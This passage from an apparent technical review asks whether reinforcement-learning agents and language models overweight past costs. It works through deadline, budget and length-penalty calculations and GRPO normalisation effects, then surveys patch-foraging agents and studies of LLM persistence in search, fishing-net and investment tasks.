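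In the corridor example, the slope falls considerably if the designers assign corridors at random in even a small share of the training runs and the agent can't tell these runs from the others. Doing this in a tenth of the runs lowers the slope from 0.5 to 0.28, and doing it in half lowers it to 0.04. The effect is this large because an agent with a choice rarely takes the costly corridor, so the assigned runs soon make up most of its experience there.

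If the agent can tell whether it chose the corridor or was assigned it, it will learn a separate rule for each case. It will treat cost as a sign of quality when it chose the corridor and ignore cost when it didn't, and both rules are correct. A tester who assigns corridors would then measure a slope of zero, even though the agent still relies on past cost when it chooses for itself. To detect that reliance, the tester would have to let the agent choose its corridor and then secretly replace the prize with one of random quality.

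## How budgets, deadlines and length penalties make past cost matter

A forgetful agent treats past cost as evidence about something it can't observe. Past cost can also matter to an agent that observes everything, if what it has spent changes what it can still earn or what the next step will cost, as happens under a deadline, a token budget or a penalty whose rate changes. An agent trained under such rules should respond to past spending, sometimes by giving up and sometimes by persisting, and neither response is necessarily a bias.

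### When only the total counts

Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.6 or gamble on a 50% chance of 1. If it maximises its expected total, it takes the 0.6 whatever it has already spent. Now suppose its designers reward it only for finishing with a total above zero. After spending 0.2, the agent is sure to succeed with the safe option, which leaves it with 0.4. After spending 0.8, the safe option leaves it at −0.2, while the gamble gets it above zero half the time. It should therefore gamble only after the higher cost, like a bettor trying to win back losses. (The worked examples in this section are calculations, not experimental results, except where a source is named.)

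To learn this behaviour, the agent has to know its running total. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add the total to the state and call it the stock. After each reward r, the stock c changes as follows:

c ← (c + r) / γ

Dividing by the discount factor γ keeps past rewards in the same units as future ones. Without discounting, the stock is the starting value plus all the rewards so far.

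The agent then maximises the average of f(c + G), where G is the return still to come and f describes how much the designers value each total. In ordinary reinforcement learning f(x) = x, so the stock adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the choice. Without discounting, an exponential f doesn't let the stock affect the choice either, because e^(c+G) = e^c × e^G and the stock multiplies every option by the same number. With a threshold or a target, c can't be separated from G like this, so the best action can depend on the stock.

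Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent that could finish the Atari game *Pong* with various chosen scores, depending on its starting stock. Such an agent should stop trying to score once it reaches its target, even though the game ahead is the same as before.

In such cases, the agent's past spending changes how much a future reward is worth under its objective, so the futures are not identical in the way the past-cost slope requires. A tester who overlooked the threshold would measure a slope and mistake the agent's correct response for a bias.

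### Deadlines and shared budgets

Under a deadline, each step an agent takes leaves one fewer for later. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that many standard training tasks ended after a fixed number of steps, but the agent could not observe how many were left. Situations that differed only in the time remaining therefore looked the same to the agent, which is a form of state aliasing.

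In one of their examples, an agent moved around a grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. The agent lost 1 point per move, and every run ended after three steps. An agent with a clock stayed put when both goals were too far away, while one without a clock always set off for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.

Bootstrapping caused this mistake by spreading value to places from which the goal was out of reach. A cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49. For cells further out, the agent without a clock learns

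V = ⅔ × (−1 + 0.99 × V of the best neighbour) − ⅓,

because the run ends after a third of its moves. Applying this rule repeatedly gives values of about 31, 20 and 12 for cells two, three and four moves from the goal. The last should be zero, since four moves are more than the agent has.

A deadline can also make an agent take more risks as it approaches. In another of the team's examples, a car is stuck in a slow queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit in time. Waiting moves it forward one place half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. Suppose the car is one place from the exit, and an attempt to overtake that fails without a crash leaves it where it was. With one step left, the car should overtake, because that gives it an 80% chance of reaching the exit, compared with 50% if it waits. With two steps left, waiting first is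 slightly better, with a 90% chance compared with 88% for overtaking first.

The driver grows more reckless because less time is left, though this could look like escalating commitment. A tester can't separate the effect of steps taken from that of steps left unless the limit varies.

A shared token budget works in much the same way. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve three maths problems in one response of at most 5,120 tokens. The models earned reward for correct, properly formatted answers, and using more tokens within the limit did not reduce that reward. A long first solution therefore mattered only because it left fewer tokens for the other two. A model with 2,000 tokens left for two problems should treat them the same way whether it started with 5,120 tokens or 3,000.

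The models' responses stayed short after the pressure was removed. When Yang and colleagues tested them on one problem at a time, with up to 32,768 tokens available, the models used 16–63% fewer tokens than before this training. The larger model became more accurate on all five benchmarks and the smaller one on three. An agent trained under a budget might likewise keep responding to the steps or compute it has already used when it no longer has a budget, but the researchers did not test for that.

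### The shape of a length penalty

Designers can subtract a length penalty from the reward instead of setting a hard limit. Let P(n) be the total penalty after n tokens. Writing k more tokens adds P(n + k) − P(n) to the penalty, and a model should continue if its expected reward from continuing is larger than this increase. The penalty already incurred matters only if the increase depends on n.

Suppose that 300 more tokens give a model a 40% chance of a success worth 1, and that it otherwise stops with nothing. Compare three penalties that all charge 0.002 per token. A linear penalty charges for every token, a budget penalty only for tokens after the 400th, and a capped penalty only for the first 400. The table shows the expected gain from continuing:

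| Tokens already spent | Linear penalty | Budget penalty | Capped penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 250 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 600 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Under the linear penalty, the model should stop regardless of how many tokens it has already used. Under the budget penalty, it should continue if it has used few tokens and stop if it has used many. The capped penalty has the opposite effect. Once the model has reached the cap, further tokens add no penalty, so it should keep going, which looks to an observer like the sunk-cost fallacy.

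The cap has a stronger effect on a model that plans ahead and can make repeated attempts. Its first attempt costs 0.6, its second costs 0.2, and later ones are free. With no limit on length, it will eventually succeed, so the plan is worth 0.28 at the start. The model should therefore begin the task, even though a single attempt wouldn't be worthwhile on its own, and keep trying until it succeeds.

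### Reward designs from 2026

In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) used a budget penalty to train models that assign probabilities to a list of options. A model is rewarded for how much reasoning improves its probabilities, minus 0.0001 for every token beyond a budget of 3,072. This penalty is too small to affect most decisions, because another 300 tokens lower the reward by at most 0.03, and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response keeps the total penalty to about 0.10. The number of tokens already used should therefore affect the model's choice only when the expected gain from continuing is very small.

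Tighter budgets did hurt long calculations. The researchers tested their 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. It scored 52.9% after training with a budget of 512 tokens, 59.9% with 3,072 and 61.7% with no length penalty. With a budget of 2,048, its accuracy fell by 5.9 points on questions that had previously taken it 2,048–4,095 tokens, but rose by 2.5 points on those that had taken fewer than 512. A budget penalty should have this effect, but questions that have already taken many tokens often need many more, so the result doesn't show that the model responded to the number of tokens it had already used rather than the number it still needed.

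*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on length. The factor is 1 for short responses, falls linearly around the budget, and is 0 for anything longer. Suppose it falls from 1 to 0 between 800 and 1,200 tokens, and that a model can guess now with a 30% chance of being right or write 300 more tokens for a 40% chance. After 400 tokens it should continue. After 800 it should guess, because the factor at 1,100 tokens is 0.25, so continuing has an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, compared with 0.3 for guessing. After 1,200, extra tokens no longer reduce the reward, as under a capped penalty, but the model has no reason to guess or continue because even a correct answer earns nothing.

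The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more selective length penalty in an industrial system that predicts shoppers' searches. Training compares the lengths of responses to the same input only if they pass a quality check, and penalizes only length above that input's budget. If failed responses receive no length penalty, as this implies, tokens already used lower the reward only when the model succeeds. With the budget penalty from the table, continuing after 250 tokens would then be worth 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.28 instead of 0.1, which would weaken the incentive to give up.

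None of these designs caps a penalty subtracted from the reward. A limit on how low a score can go could still cap the penalty by accident. Zhuang and colleagues limit scores to 5 below the average for the same question, but a length penalty of 0.10 can't push a response close to that limit.

### One score for a whole response

Language models often receive a single reward at the end of a response, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls an outcome-level reward. If this reward includes a length penalty, training penalizes each token for all the tokens before it as well as those after it.

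Counting past penalties when crediting a later action adds noise to training but no bias, because their effect on the update averages to zero, as it does in the simplest policy-gradient method. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) proves this for language models, where the cost of the tokens already written is fixed before the model chooses the next one.

The cancellation fails in a widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives every token in response i the same score, called its advantage:

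Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here Rᵢ is the reward for the response. The standard version also divides each response's update by its length. Liu and colleagues show that subtracting the group mean is harmless because it only rescales the update, but the two divisions are not harmless.

### Dividing by length

Dividing by a response's length makes the weight of past cost depend on what the model does next, because that choice affects the final length. Liu and colleagues point out that this division favours shorter responses among correct answers and longer responses among wrong ones, since a long response spreads the same penalty over more tokens.

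The division can also make a model more persistent after it has spent more. Return to the linear penalty, under which continuing always loses 0.2 on average. Suppose the average reward in the group is −0.4, and leave out the division by standard deviation:

| Tokens already spent | Advantage per token if it stops | Average advantage per token if it continues | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
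| 100 | +0.20 / 100 = +0.0020 | 0 / 400 = 0 | Stopping |
| 600 | −0.80 / 600 = −0.0013 | −1.00 / 900 = −0.0011 | Continuing |

The switch comes at 300 tokens. After that, the model is so far behind the group that writing more reduces its blame per token, even though it also lowers its expected total reward. This division gives a linear penalty a positive past-cost slope, when the penalty alone should make past spending irrelevant. An ordinary token penalty can therefore lead to escalating persistence, but this does not imply a preference for the costlier of two familiar rewards, as in the two-door test.

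The experiments measured a simpler effect, the growth of long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on maths questions with standard GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version that omits both divisions. Under standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. The researchers also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, a related method, and found that all five divided by response length, although the PPO formula does not.

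Other work supports this explanation. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right ones. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO's division wrote longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right. That difference alone is weak evidence, because hard questions tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong.

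Researchers disagree about the size of the bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is modest in GRPO, where right and wrong responses roughly balance, and larger in a variant called GSPO. Designers can easily avoid it by dividing every response's loss by the same constant, or by the total number of tokens in the batch, as Zhuang and colleagues do.

### Dividing by the spread of the group

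Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a plain sum of costs into a contest between responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per question, this division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so the response with the higher reward wins by the same amount however close the two rewards were.

Each response is then scored by the threshold objective from the start of this section, with its rival's total as the threshold. If the rival's total is zero, a model that has spent 0.2 should take the certain 0.6, but one that has spent 0.8 should gamble, because the certain 0.6 would leave its total below zero. Past cost therefore affects the best choice even though the designers chose an additive penalty.

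Larger groups weaken this effect. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that the error from using a finite group shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G grows with the number of responses. In a very large group, one response barely changes the standard deviation, so past costs cancel again within each question.

The division still gives some questions more weight than others. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a question it solves 1% of the time has about five times the weight of one it solves half the time. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that training maximises an arcsine transformation of the success rate instead of the rate itself. This changes which questions the model learns most from, but it creates no past-cost slope.

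A length penalty causes a further problem when all the responses in a group are wrong, because designers can't then weaken the pressure for brevity by lowering the penalty rate. Suppose four wrong answers have penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. After division by the group's standard deviation, their advantages run from about +1.3 to −1.3. If every penalty were ten times larger, the advantages would be the same.

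There are still reasons to divide by each question's standard deviation. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, proves that this can speed up learning under certain conditions. In Ge's experiments, it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no reliable difference at 7 billion. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing both divisions makes the updates noisier.

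### Why one score teaches stopping poorly

Even without these biases, a single score gives a model little information about when it should have stopped. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its confidence in the right answer typically levelled off after about 1,650 tokens, but the same responses ran to about 3,700. Compared with stopping at the best moment, the extra reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one on 21% of problems and corrected a wrong one on only 5%.

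The researchers used GRPO to train several versions of the model to stop sooner. On competition maths problems, a simple length penalty shortened the reasoning by 5.9% on average, and the best of the per-problem budgets shortened it by 4.5%. In every version, confidence still levelled off at about 1,650 tokens. The simple penalty mostly cut very long responses in which the model had reached a right answer and then abandoned it, but the median response became slightly longer.

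Jayabahu and Adeleke attribute this to credit assignment, the problem of working out which choices led to a result. A single number for about 5,000 tokens doesn't indicate which token should have been the last. Training the model to imitate responses that stopped at the right point didn't work either. The tokens that end the reasoning made up only 0.34% of the tokens it was learning from, so they had almost no influence.

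Other teams have achieved much larger cuts with a single score. Bondarenko and colleagues made responses 2.4 times shorter on average, and Zhuang and colleagues cut the average length of one model's reasoning by 65%. More than half of that model's responses had been hitting the token limit, so much of the saving may again have come from the longest ones. A single score can make a model briefer. The negative result, which comes from one model, concerns whether a model learns from the score when to stop on each problem.

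A model may therefore keep reasoning after it has settled on an answer because it never learned when to stop, even though this can look like reluctance to waste earlier effort. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would have to vary the number of tokens already used while keeping the problem and the progress on it the same.

### The cost of reconsidering

An agent may also stick to a plan because the expected gain from reconsidering is smaller than the compute penalty. Suppose reconsidering partway through a task incurs a penalty of 0.1 and, one time in five, finds a plan that is better by 0.3. The average gain is 0.06, so reconsidering would lose 0.04 on average and the agent should carry on.

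The agent ignores past cost in this calculation, so it behaves the same way after spending 0.1 or 0.8. An observer who knows about the better plan will see the agent persist with a worse one in a fifth of cases, but the past-cost slope is zero because that fraction doesn't change with how much the agent has spent. If the cost of reconsidering falls to 0.02, the agent should reconsider regardless of past spending.

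An agent can become more persistent as it spends more if past spending raises the cost of reconsidering. For example, it might have to reread everything it has written. If reconsidering has an expected benefit of 0.06 and costs 0.02 plus 0.0001 for each token in the transcript, it is worthwhile only up to 400 tokens. The agent is still responding to a future cost, so giving it a short summary to reread instead should remove the effect.

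Zhuang and colleagues built a similar trade-off into their models, which make a quick first estimate and reason further only if no option has a probability of at least 0.9. On a set of 7,800 questions, their largest model reasoned further on 61%. This raised its accuracy on that subset from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 errors and introducing 94. The decision to reason further depends on the model's confidence in its first estimate, not on how much computation it has already used.

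Under a budget penalty, the same past token use can make a model give up or persist, depending on which option uses more tokens. With the StartLux penalty, a model that has written 2,000 tokens can write another 1,000 without penalty, but one that has used up its budget of 3,072 loses 0.1 in reward for them. Once the budget is used up, a model should therefore abandon a calculation if finishing it would take another 1,000 tokens for an expected gain of 0.06. If reconsidering a plan would take as many tokens for the same expected gain, the model should keep the plan.

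## What trained agents have been found to do

The experiments that come closest to testing the prediction measure persistence, meaning how long an agent stays with something it has started. None includes the two-door test. Some use agents trained from scratch in simulated worlds, where everything about the training is known. Others use language models, which had already learned from human text.

### Staying longer after a longer journey

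Biologists study persistence with a problem called patch foraging. An animal feeds in a patch, such as a berry bush, where food gets scarcer the longer it stays, and it has to decide when to travel to a fresh patch. According to the marginal value theorem, the animal does best to leave when the patch's current rate of reward falls below the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time.

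Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 12 agents on a simulated patch-foraging task. Each agent moved around a flat world, 32 metres square, with two patches. Inside a patch, the reward started at 1/30 per step and shrank by about 1% with every step. The agent earned nothing outside the patches, and entering one patch restored the reward in the other. The distance between the patches stayed the same within an episode (a single run of the task) but varied between episodes.

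The trained agents left a patch after 122 steps on average, and stayed about ten steps longer for every extra metre of distance. The marginal value theorem prescribes this pattern, because leaving is less attractive when the next patch is far away, so the agent should take more from the patch it is in. The longer stays after longer journeys therefore need not be a sunk-cost effect, although they resemble one.

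For the rewards in this experiment, the best length of stay, n, approximately satisfies

e^(0.01n) = 1 + 0.01(n + T),

where T is the number of steps it takes to reach the next patch. (This formula and the figures that follow from it are calculations, not results from the paper.) If travel takes 40 steps, the agent should stay for 78, until the patch yields 46% of its starting reward. If travel takes 80 steps, it should stay for 105, until the patch yields 35%. The journey the agent has just made doesn't appear in the formula. If one journey happened to take 80 steps but all later ones took 40, the best stay would still be 78 steps.

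In the experiment, the agent's last journey was always as long as its next one, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. Varying their lengths independently would help, but an agent that can't see how far away the next patch is could still reasonably use its last journey to estimate the distance. Past travel would then matter as evidence, much as past cost does for the forgetful investor.

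The agents stayed in patches an average of 15.8 steps longer than the theorem prescribes. People and other animals often overstay too in laboratory versions of the task. But the theorem ignores discounting, and the agents' training discounted later rewards, which makes a fresh patch many steps away less attractive. Wispinski and colleagues therefore simulated the choice between leaving at once and staying one more step, using each agent's own discount factor. By this standard the agents stayed 0.9 steps too long, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Agents with discount factors closer to 1 also came closer to the undiscounted optimum, as they should if discounting explains the overstaying.

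Compared with the discounted optimum, the agents stayed too long when the patch distance was 6 or 8 metres and left too early when it was 12. If longer journeys had made the agents overvalue the patches they reached, the excess time they spent there should have grown with distance. Instead, it shrank and then became negative. This is only weak evidence against a past-cost effect, because an agent that hadn't fully adapted to each distance, and behaved as if every journey were closer to the average length, would show the same pattern.

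The researchers also examined the recurrent network of one agent. Some units became more active while the agent was in a patch, and their activity rose further before the agent left when the patches were far apart. The researchers compare this to a threshold for leaving that depends on a running average of recent rewards. Such a threshold could produce a real past-cost effect, because one unusually long journey would lower the average and the agent would then stay too long in the next patch, even if the journey after that was short. Whether these agents would do this is conjecture, since no episode included an unusually long journey.

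Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared three learning algorithms on a similar task on a two-dimensional grid. DreamerV2 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy on sequences predicted by that network. PPO and R2D2 learn without one. The patches were three, five, seven or nine squares apart. By the researchers' formula, the best time to stay in a patch is 24 steps at the shortest distance and 40 at the longest (calculated from their settings).

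DreamerV2 stayed for close to the best length of time at all four distances, though it tended to stay slightly too long. PPO stayed much too long at every distance, and R2D2 didn't learn the task. PPO stayed longest when the patches were closest together, which is when it should have left soonest. Overvaluing a patch after a long journey would have produced the opposite pattern.

Fonseca and colleagues may be right to credit the world model for DreamerV2's success, but they compared DreamerV2 with only one working algorithm that lacked a world model, and they tuned neither. They also measured all the agents against the undiscounted optimum, so some of the overstaying may have been correct for agents that discount later rewards.

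Neither study penalized the agents for moving. Travel only took up time in which they could have been earning rewards, so even an unconfounded effect of past travel time would not have shown how step penalties affect agents.

### Agents with no way to stop

*The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports a "sunk cost fallacy" in deep reinforcement learning, but it uses the term for the tendency to continue an episode until it ends, not for overvaluing what was costly to reach. Standard algorithms give the agent no action for ending an episode early. An agent that wanders into a useless branch of a maze therefore has to keep moving until the episode is over, even if it has been down that branch many times.

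An agent with no option to quit continues no matter how many steps or how much compute its start took, so its behaviour can't show whether it values what it has already used.

The researchers' remedy, called LEAST (short for "learn to stop"), ends an episode when the agent's estimate of the reward still to come falls below the median estimate at the same step of recent episodes. It is more lenient in unfamiliar situations, where the agent may have more to learn. If the recent median is 50 and the current estimate is 40, LEAST would normally stop the episode. But if the critic's learning signal is twice as strong as usual, the threshold halves to 25 and the episode continues. The rule doesn't use the cost of the episode so far.

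Stopping early made training more efficient. In the largest of three mazes, a standard agent stalled at a score of about 60 out of 100, while an agent with LEAST did almost as well as in the smaller mazes. LEAST also improved several algorithms on simulated robot-control tasks. The benefit came largely from storing fewer experiences from which the agents had nothing left to learn. These results concern wasted practice and provide no evidence for or against a past-cost slope.

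### Language models sent down a dead end

Language-model agents can usually change course, so researchers can test whether earlier work makes them less likely to. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models questions about 200 small fictional worlds, each described in at most a few dozen short documents. One question asked which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. A chain of four documents led to the answer, while another chain, starting from the event's organising committee, led nowhere. The model could make up to 12 calls to search the collection and open documents.

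Before the model began, the researchers inserted a record of ten earlier searches into the conversation, as if the model had made them itself. In the dead-end version, the searches followed the useless chain. In the neutral version, they turned up irrelevant documents from the same world. The two records had the same structure and almost the same length. The researchers counted a model as switching strategy if at least one of the searches it then made itself returned mostly documents from the productive route.

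Without any earlier record, all nine models in this comparison switched every time. With a record, they switched this often:

| Model | After neutral searches | After dead-end searches | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
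| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |

The drop in switching was statistically significant in every model but MiniMax M2.5. It was usually modest, except in Qwen3-Next, where two dead-end steps were enough to cause a large drop. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, took part in other tests but not this one, because its safety system blocked the fabricated records.

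The neutral record is a good control for the amount of past work because both records contained ten searches and left the model with 12 calls. The ten neutral searches had no effect on eight of the nine models, so past work alone didn't make those models persist. Their persistence depended on the work having followed a particular path.

This fits a reluctance to abandon a path the model had invested in, but there is a simpler explanation. The dead-end record filled the conversation with names and search terms from the useless chain, and the user then told the model to continue from where it had left off. That text alone could lead a model to run more searches of the same kind, even if it gave no weight to the effort already spent.

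Xiao and Yu also tested whether it mattered whose work it was. They replaced the search record with a short summary, described as either the model's own work or notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in any of the ten models, and for eight they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The largest measured difference was in Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points less often when the work was described as someone else's, whereas an agent attached to its own effort should switch less often after its own work. But the models only read about the work in both versions, so the test doesn't show how they would treat work they had done themselves.

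In a further exploratory test, the models did the searches themselves. Instead of inserting a record, the researchers rigged the search tool so that a model's first five searches favoured the dead end. Many runs finished before the model made a sixth search, which makes the results hard to interpret. Qwen3-Next made a sixth search in only 25 of 200 runs and switched in 24 of them, but those few runs may have been unusual. Claude Opus 5 gives a cleaner comparison because it made a sixth search in 199 of 200 runs. It switched in 85% of them, the same rate as after the fabricated dead end. At least for this model, a real history and a fabricated one seem to have had similar effects, although the real one was shorter and had no neutral version to compare it with.

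### Progress that switching would destroy

In the search task, a model lost nothing of value by changing course. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) also used a game in which switching loses progress. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, but each net can hold only one kind. Each turn, the game offers some number of each. Switching to a different kind empties the net, and the numbers offered change over time, sometimes suddenly.

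In this game, the animals already in the net matter only because they reduce how many more the player needs. As an invented example, suppose a net that holds 20 animals already contains 12 crabs, and the offers stay at two crabs or five fish per turn. Finishing with crabs takes four more turns, and so does starting again with fish. If the fish offer rises to seven, starting again takes only three turns, so the player should throw away the 12 crabs.

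The researchers calculated the value of switching at each point in the game and estimated each player's indifference point, the value at which the player was equally likely to switch or stay. An ideal player has an indifference point of zero. A positive number means that switching has to be clearly better before the player will do it. They ran each model 40 times and compared the results with data from an earlier experiment on people:

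| Player | Mean indifference point | Mean nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it switched too rarely for the researchers to estimate its indifference point. It kept its first choice in 30 of the 40 runs and switched once in each of the other 10. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, switched too readily.

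Three of the five models therefore persisted too long by a measurable amount, and a fourth hardly ever switched. This is the strongest evidence of excessive persistence in language models, because the researchers compared the models' choices with a calculated optimum that accounts for the work remaining. But the indifference point is an average over the whole game, so it isn't a past-cost slope. It doesn't show whether players became more reluctant to switch as the net filled up than the decrease in remaining work justified.

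A general habit of repeating the last choice would also raise the indifference point, and the main experiment in the same paper suggests that some models have this habit. In that experiment, the player repeatedly chose which of six potions to try to make, and could change potions without losing any progress. People chose the same potion as on the previous turn 54% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did so 93% of the time. GPT-5 had usually found a recipe that worked and kept using it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely tried another potion even though only 7% of its attempts succeeded. The same habit, rather than the animals in its net, may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not switch in the fishing game.

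The habit of repeating choices can't explain every result. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated its choice of potion 53% of the time, about as often as people did, yet it persisted too long in the fishing game. This makes it the best candidate for a human-like reluctance to lose progress. But Molinaro and colleagues warn that the human data from the fishing game were publicly available, so Gemini may have been trained on them.

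### Deciding about a written case

Models look much more rational when they only have to read about an investment and decide what to do next. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B short cases about failing projects, with or without a sentence about earlier spending. The cases either came from textbooks or described invented projects. Some prompts named the psychological effect under study, and some told the model that it was agreeable or sceptical.

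Each of the 12 combinations of these conditions had 160 responses. In nine of them, mentioning the earlier spending made no difference to how often the model chose to continue. In the other three, the difference was at most 1.9 percentage points. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 points. Bose also cites tests by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in all eight models examined.

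The cases were easy, however, because they stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The results are also so uniform that the model must have given almost the same answer every time. If it had chosen to continue in 30% of cases, chance alone would typically have produced differences of about 5 points (calculated from the sample size). A model that nearly always abandons the project has little room to show a bias. The experiment therefore rules out a human-sized effect in clear cases, but past costs could still have a small effect on close decisions.

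Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, used a classic experiment in which people tend to put more money into a failing investment if they chose it themselves. OpenAI's o4-mini played a financial executive. The company had first invested $10 million in one of its two divisions. After learning how that division had done over the next five years, the model divided another $20 million between the two. It gave the division that had received the first investment these average amounts:

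| Who chose the first investment | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

The model moved money away from the failing division, and moved slightly more when it had made the first choice itself. People in this experiment tend to do the opposite. In a second study, the model advised a vice-president instead, and it supported a plan to put more money into the failing division in 0 of 500 trials.

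Two further studies gave very different results. In one, two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. Barkett and colleagues counted 46.2% of the decisions as escalation when one copy had the final say, and 99.2% when the two were equals. In the other, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years, and it gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

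These figures are weak evidence that past spending affected the model. Every pair in the discussion study faced a failing earlier investment, so there was no group without one for comparison. The reported averages are also inconsistent. The share of money going to one division is 0.46 in one group and 0.99 in the other, which should give about 0.73 overall, but the overall figure is 0.49.

The study of the long-serving executive had no comparison group, only an even split as a benchmark. The executive in the scenario also had reasons to care about the division's future, including stock options tied to its performance. Someone who will profit from a recovery has a reason to fund the division regardless of past spending. The prompt also included an instruction to decide as a leader confronting sunk costs, which may have encouraged the model to act like one.

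The original two-stage experiment didn't vary past spending either, since the first investment was always $10 million. It measures how responsibility for a decision affects the next one, but it can't show whether a larger first investment would have led to more persistence.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the models, because no two of the four studies tested the same one. The tasks also differed in ways that probably affected the results.

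A model given a written case sees all the relevant facts together and makes one decision, while a model in the middle of a task has to notice that its approach is failing and think of another. Xiao and Yu found a similar contrast in a study of anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information received. When models had to search for evidence, putting a misleading document at the top of the first results page increased wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear effect. When the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt, order had a detectable effect in only one of ten models. The comparison is imperfect because models that had to search could miss some of the evidence, but it suggests that a model can pass a written test of a bias and still show the bias while working.

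The studies also differed in how they gave the models a history of earlier spending or work. Bose described earlier spending in a sentence, Xiao and Yu mostly used fabricated searches, and Molinaro and colleagues let the models make their own progress. A model incurs no penalty when a written case says that a company has spent $10 million. Even real searches are costly to a model only if its training penalised them, and length penalties can encourage either persistence or giving up, depending on their form.

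Dead ends raise a further difficulty because they carry information. Suppose a model has two leads that are equally likely to be right. Each takes 12 searches to follow, and only the last search shows whether the lead was right. After ten searches on the first lead, the chances are still even, but the first lead needs only two more searches while the second needs 12. The model should finish what it started. Now suppose that a correct lead has an 80% chance of paying off within ten searches. After ten fruitless searches, the probability that the first lead is right has fallen to

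(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1/6,

so the second lead is five times as likely to be right. Unless it would take far more searches to follow, the model should switch. (Both cases are invented.)

The same ten searches therefore justify persisting in one situation and quitting in the other. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, persisting was a mistake because the useless chain never reached the answer, but the models had to infer this. A model that drew the wrong conclusion from its failed searches would behave like one that persisted to avoid wasting them.

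### What human text could have taught the models

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model is pretrained on mostly human-written text. Some of that text defends continuing failing projects because so much money has already gone into them, and some explains why this reasoning is a fallacy. Barkett and colleagues suggest that models may inherit the bias from such text, but a model could equally well have learned the warning against it. It could also have learned both, and apply the warning to a question that looks like a textbook exercise while showing the bias in a long task where nothing cues the warning.

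Models may also have learned how people are supposed to behave in psychology experiments. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B on a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which the other participants all give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When the prompt named the experiment, the model gave the same wrong answer 83% of the time, sometimes after first giving the correct one. It never did so when the prompt presented the test as an ordinary task. Naming the sunk-cost effect had no comparable result. The model may have recognised a well-known mistake and avoided it, or the sunk-cost cases may have been too easy for the label to matter.

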